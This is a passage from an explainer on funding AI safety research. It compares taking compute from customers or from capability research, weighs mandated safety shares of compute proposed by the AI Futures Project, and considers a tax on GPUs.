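| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Early safety research is cheap because a company then has less computing power and weaker models to offer customers. It also protects against nearly all future danger.

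### Customers or capability research

The regulator could instead take the computing power from capability research. That slows progress, which gives researchers longer to learn before each new ability arrives, but people also live with each existing danger for longer. On balance, if the shares stay constant, a unit of computing power taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

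Which source is cheaper depends on whether those chips can serve customers afterwards. The table shows how much danger the model removes per unit of value customers lose.

| Customers' share after the 18 months | If customers pay | If capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, because the freed chips can serve them | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45%, because the freed chips can't | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Capability research is the cheaper source if finishing would raise the value customers receive by less than about 34 percent. Since value follows the square root of computing power, the break-even share is

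35.2% × 1.343² = 63.5%

Above that threshold, customers should pay for the extra safety research. Below it, capability research should pay too.

The threshold depends on other assumptions. It rises to 106.5 percent if the service budget is three times as large, which makes capability research the cheaper source whatever happens afterwards. The same is true if capability research uses more than 64 percent of the computing power to begin with. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That points towards slowing capability research, though the 73 percent also includes free users and Anthropic's internal use.

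### Where the 75 percent comes from

The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on assumed risks, so quoting it as a forecast would be a mistake. The 75 percent comes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the number only as an illustration. It also suggests that good regulation could lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve that 40 percent, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Gan's model therefore starts from the assumption that safety research works well.

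If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent. In both cases the total danger H falls by a little under half, and the 63.5 percent threshold stays the same. Given its assumptions, the model supports a proportional cut in danger.

Less favourable assumptions nearly eliminate the benefit. In one variant, safety research is much less productive, its results apply less well to stronger models, and some of it speeds up capability research. A constant share of 14.5 percent then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 98.6 to 98.1 percent.

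The advice to do safety research early also depends on how much more productive that research becomes. If the same effort becomes more than about three times as productive by the end of the period, doing more of it later could be better. The AI Futures Project wants most of any slowdown to come late, because smarter AI systems could then help with alignment. Gan's baseline keeps productivity constant, so it can't show whether the Project is right.

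Gan says the results "do not rank instrument families". The extra research in the model happens because a regulator sets the shares and can enforce them, so the result is not evidence for funding research instead of regulating. It does give some support for starting research early if there are a few years of warning.

### Required safety shares

The AI Futures Project proposes a law requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for building stronger models. The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise once regulators saw that the arrangement worked.

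A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work mixes the two. The proposal gets around this by requiring companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to build stronger models would pay the whole cost and hand the results to its competitors. However, companies might keep their most advanced code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant.

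Gan's formula gives a rough idea of the delay. If the share for capability research changes from 50 percent to x percent, the last ability arrives in month

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ √(x ÷ 50))

With 5 percent, the last ability arrives in month 33 instead of month 18, and this 15-month delay would exceed Gan's 12-month limit. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent would. With the resulting 10 percent, the last ability arrives in month 28, a delay of 10 months. The delay stays within the limit because the share set aside for safety also advances capability.

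Others have proposed or promised similar shares. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in *Science* in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If budgets were divided like computing power in Gan's full-speed case, a third of research and development would be about 18 percent of the total, compared with 5 percent now. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Because the pledge covered a fixed stock, its share of the company's computing power would shrink as the total grew. If the total doubled every year, the pledged amount would be 1.25 percent of it after four years.

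When a mandate is dropped, the money companies save doesn't go to safety research. Requiring companies to devote a set share of their computing power to safety research solves this problem because the research is itself the mandate. But the requirement sets only the amount of effort, so companies could meet it with expensive experiments that teach little. Even well-chosen experiments have diminishing returns. In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent takes five times as much computing power but increases the rate of learning by only 62 percent.

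### A tax on chips for research

A tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, is another way to make developers pay for research. Jones raises the idea only as a question at the end of his paper on existential risk and doesn't analyse it. Unlike a required share, a tax would let an outside funder choose the research, and companies couldn't meet their obligation by relabelling their own projects.

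Suppose buyers spend $300 billion a year on such chips. A 1 percent tax would raise about $3 billion, roughly 30 times the 2024 estimate of worldwide safety spending. The field couldn't use that much well at first. The first extra $100 million would double its budget, and the other $2.9 billion would double it only about four more times. If each doubling bought the same amount of progress, a dollar of the tax would on average buy about a sixth as much progress as a dollar of that first $100 million.

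The blog post *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* objects that computing may benefit people who don't pay for it. Chip makers learn by producing, which makes later chips cheaper for everyone, and a company doesn't account for that gain. If so, economic theory implies that chips should be subsidized rather than taxed.

In the example, suppose a 1 percent tax reduces chip purchases by 1 percent, or $3 billion. If each dollar spent on chips brings others 10 cents of benefit, the tax costs society about $300 million, plus about $15 million because buyers forgo chips they valued at slightly more than the untaxed price. Research worth $2 for every dollar spent would easily justify that loss. If each dollar spent on chips instead causes 10 cents of harm, for example by speeding up dangerous development, the same fall in purchases prevents $300 million of harm.

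A flat tax also applies equally to chips used to train a frontier model and those used to read medical scans. Exempting small buyers would target the tax better, but companies might then split their purchases or rent computing power abroad.
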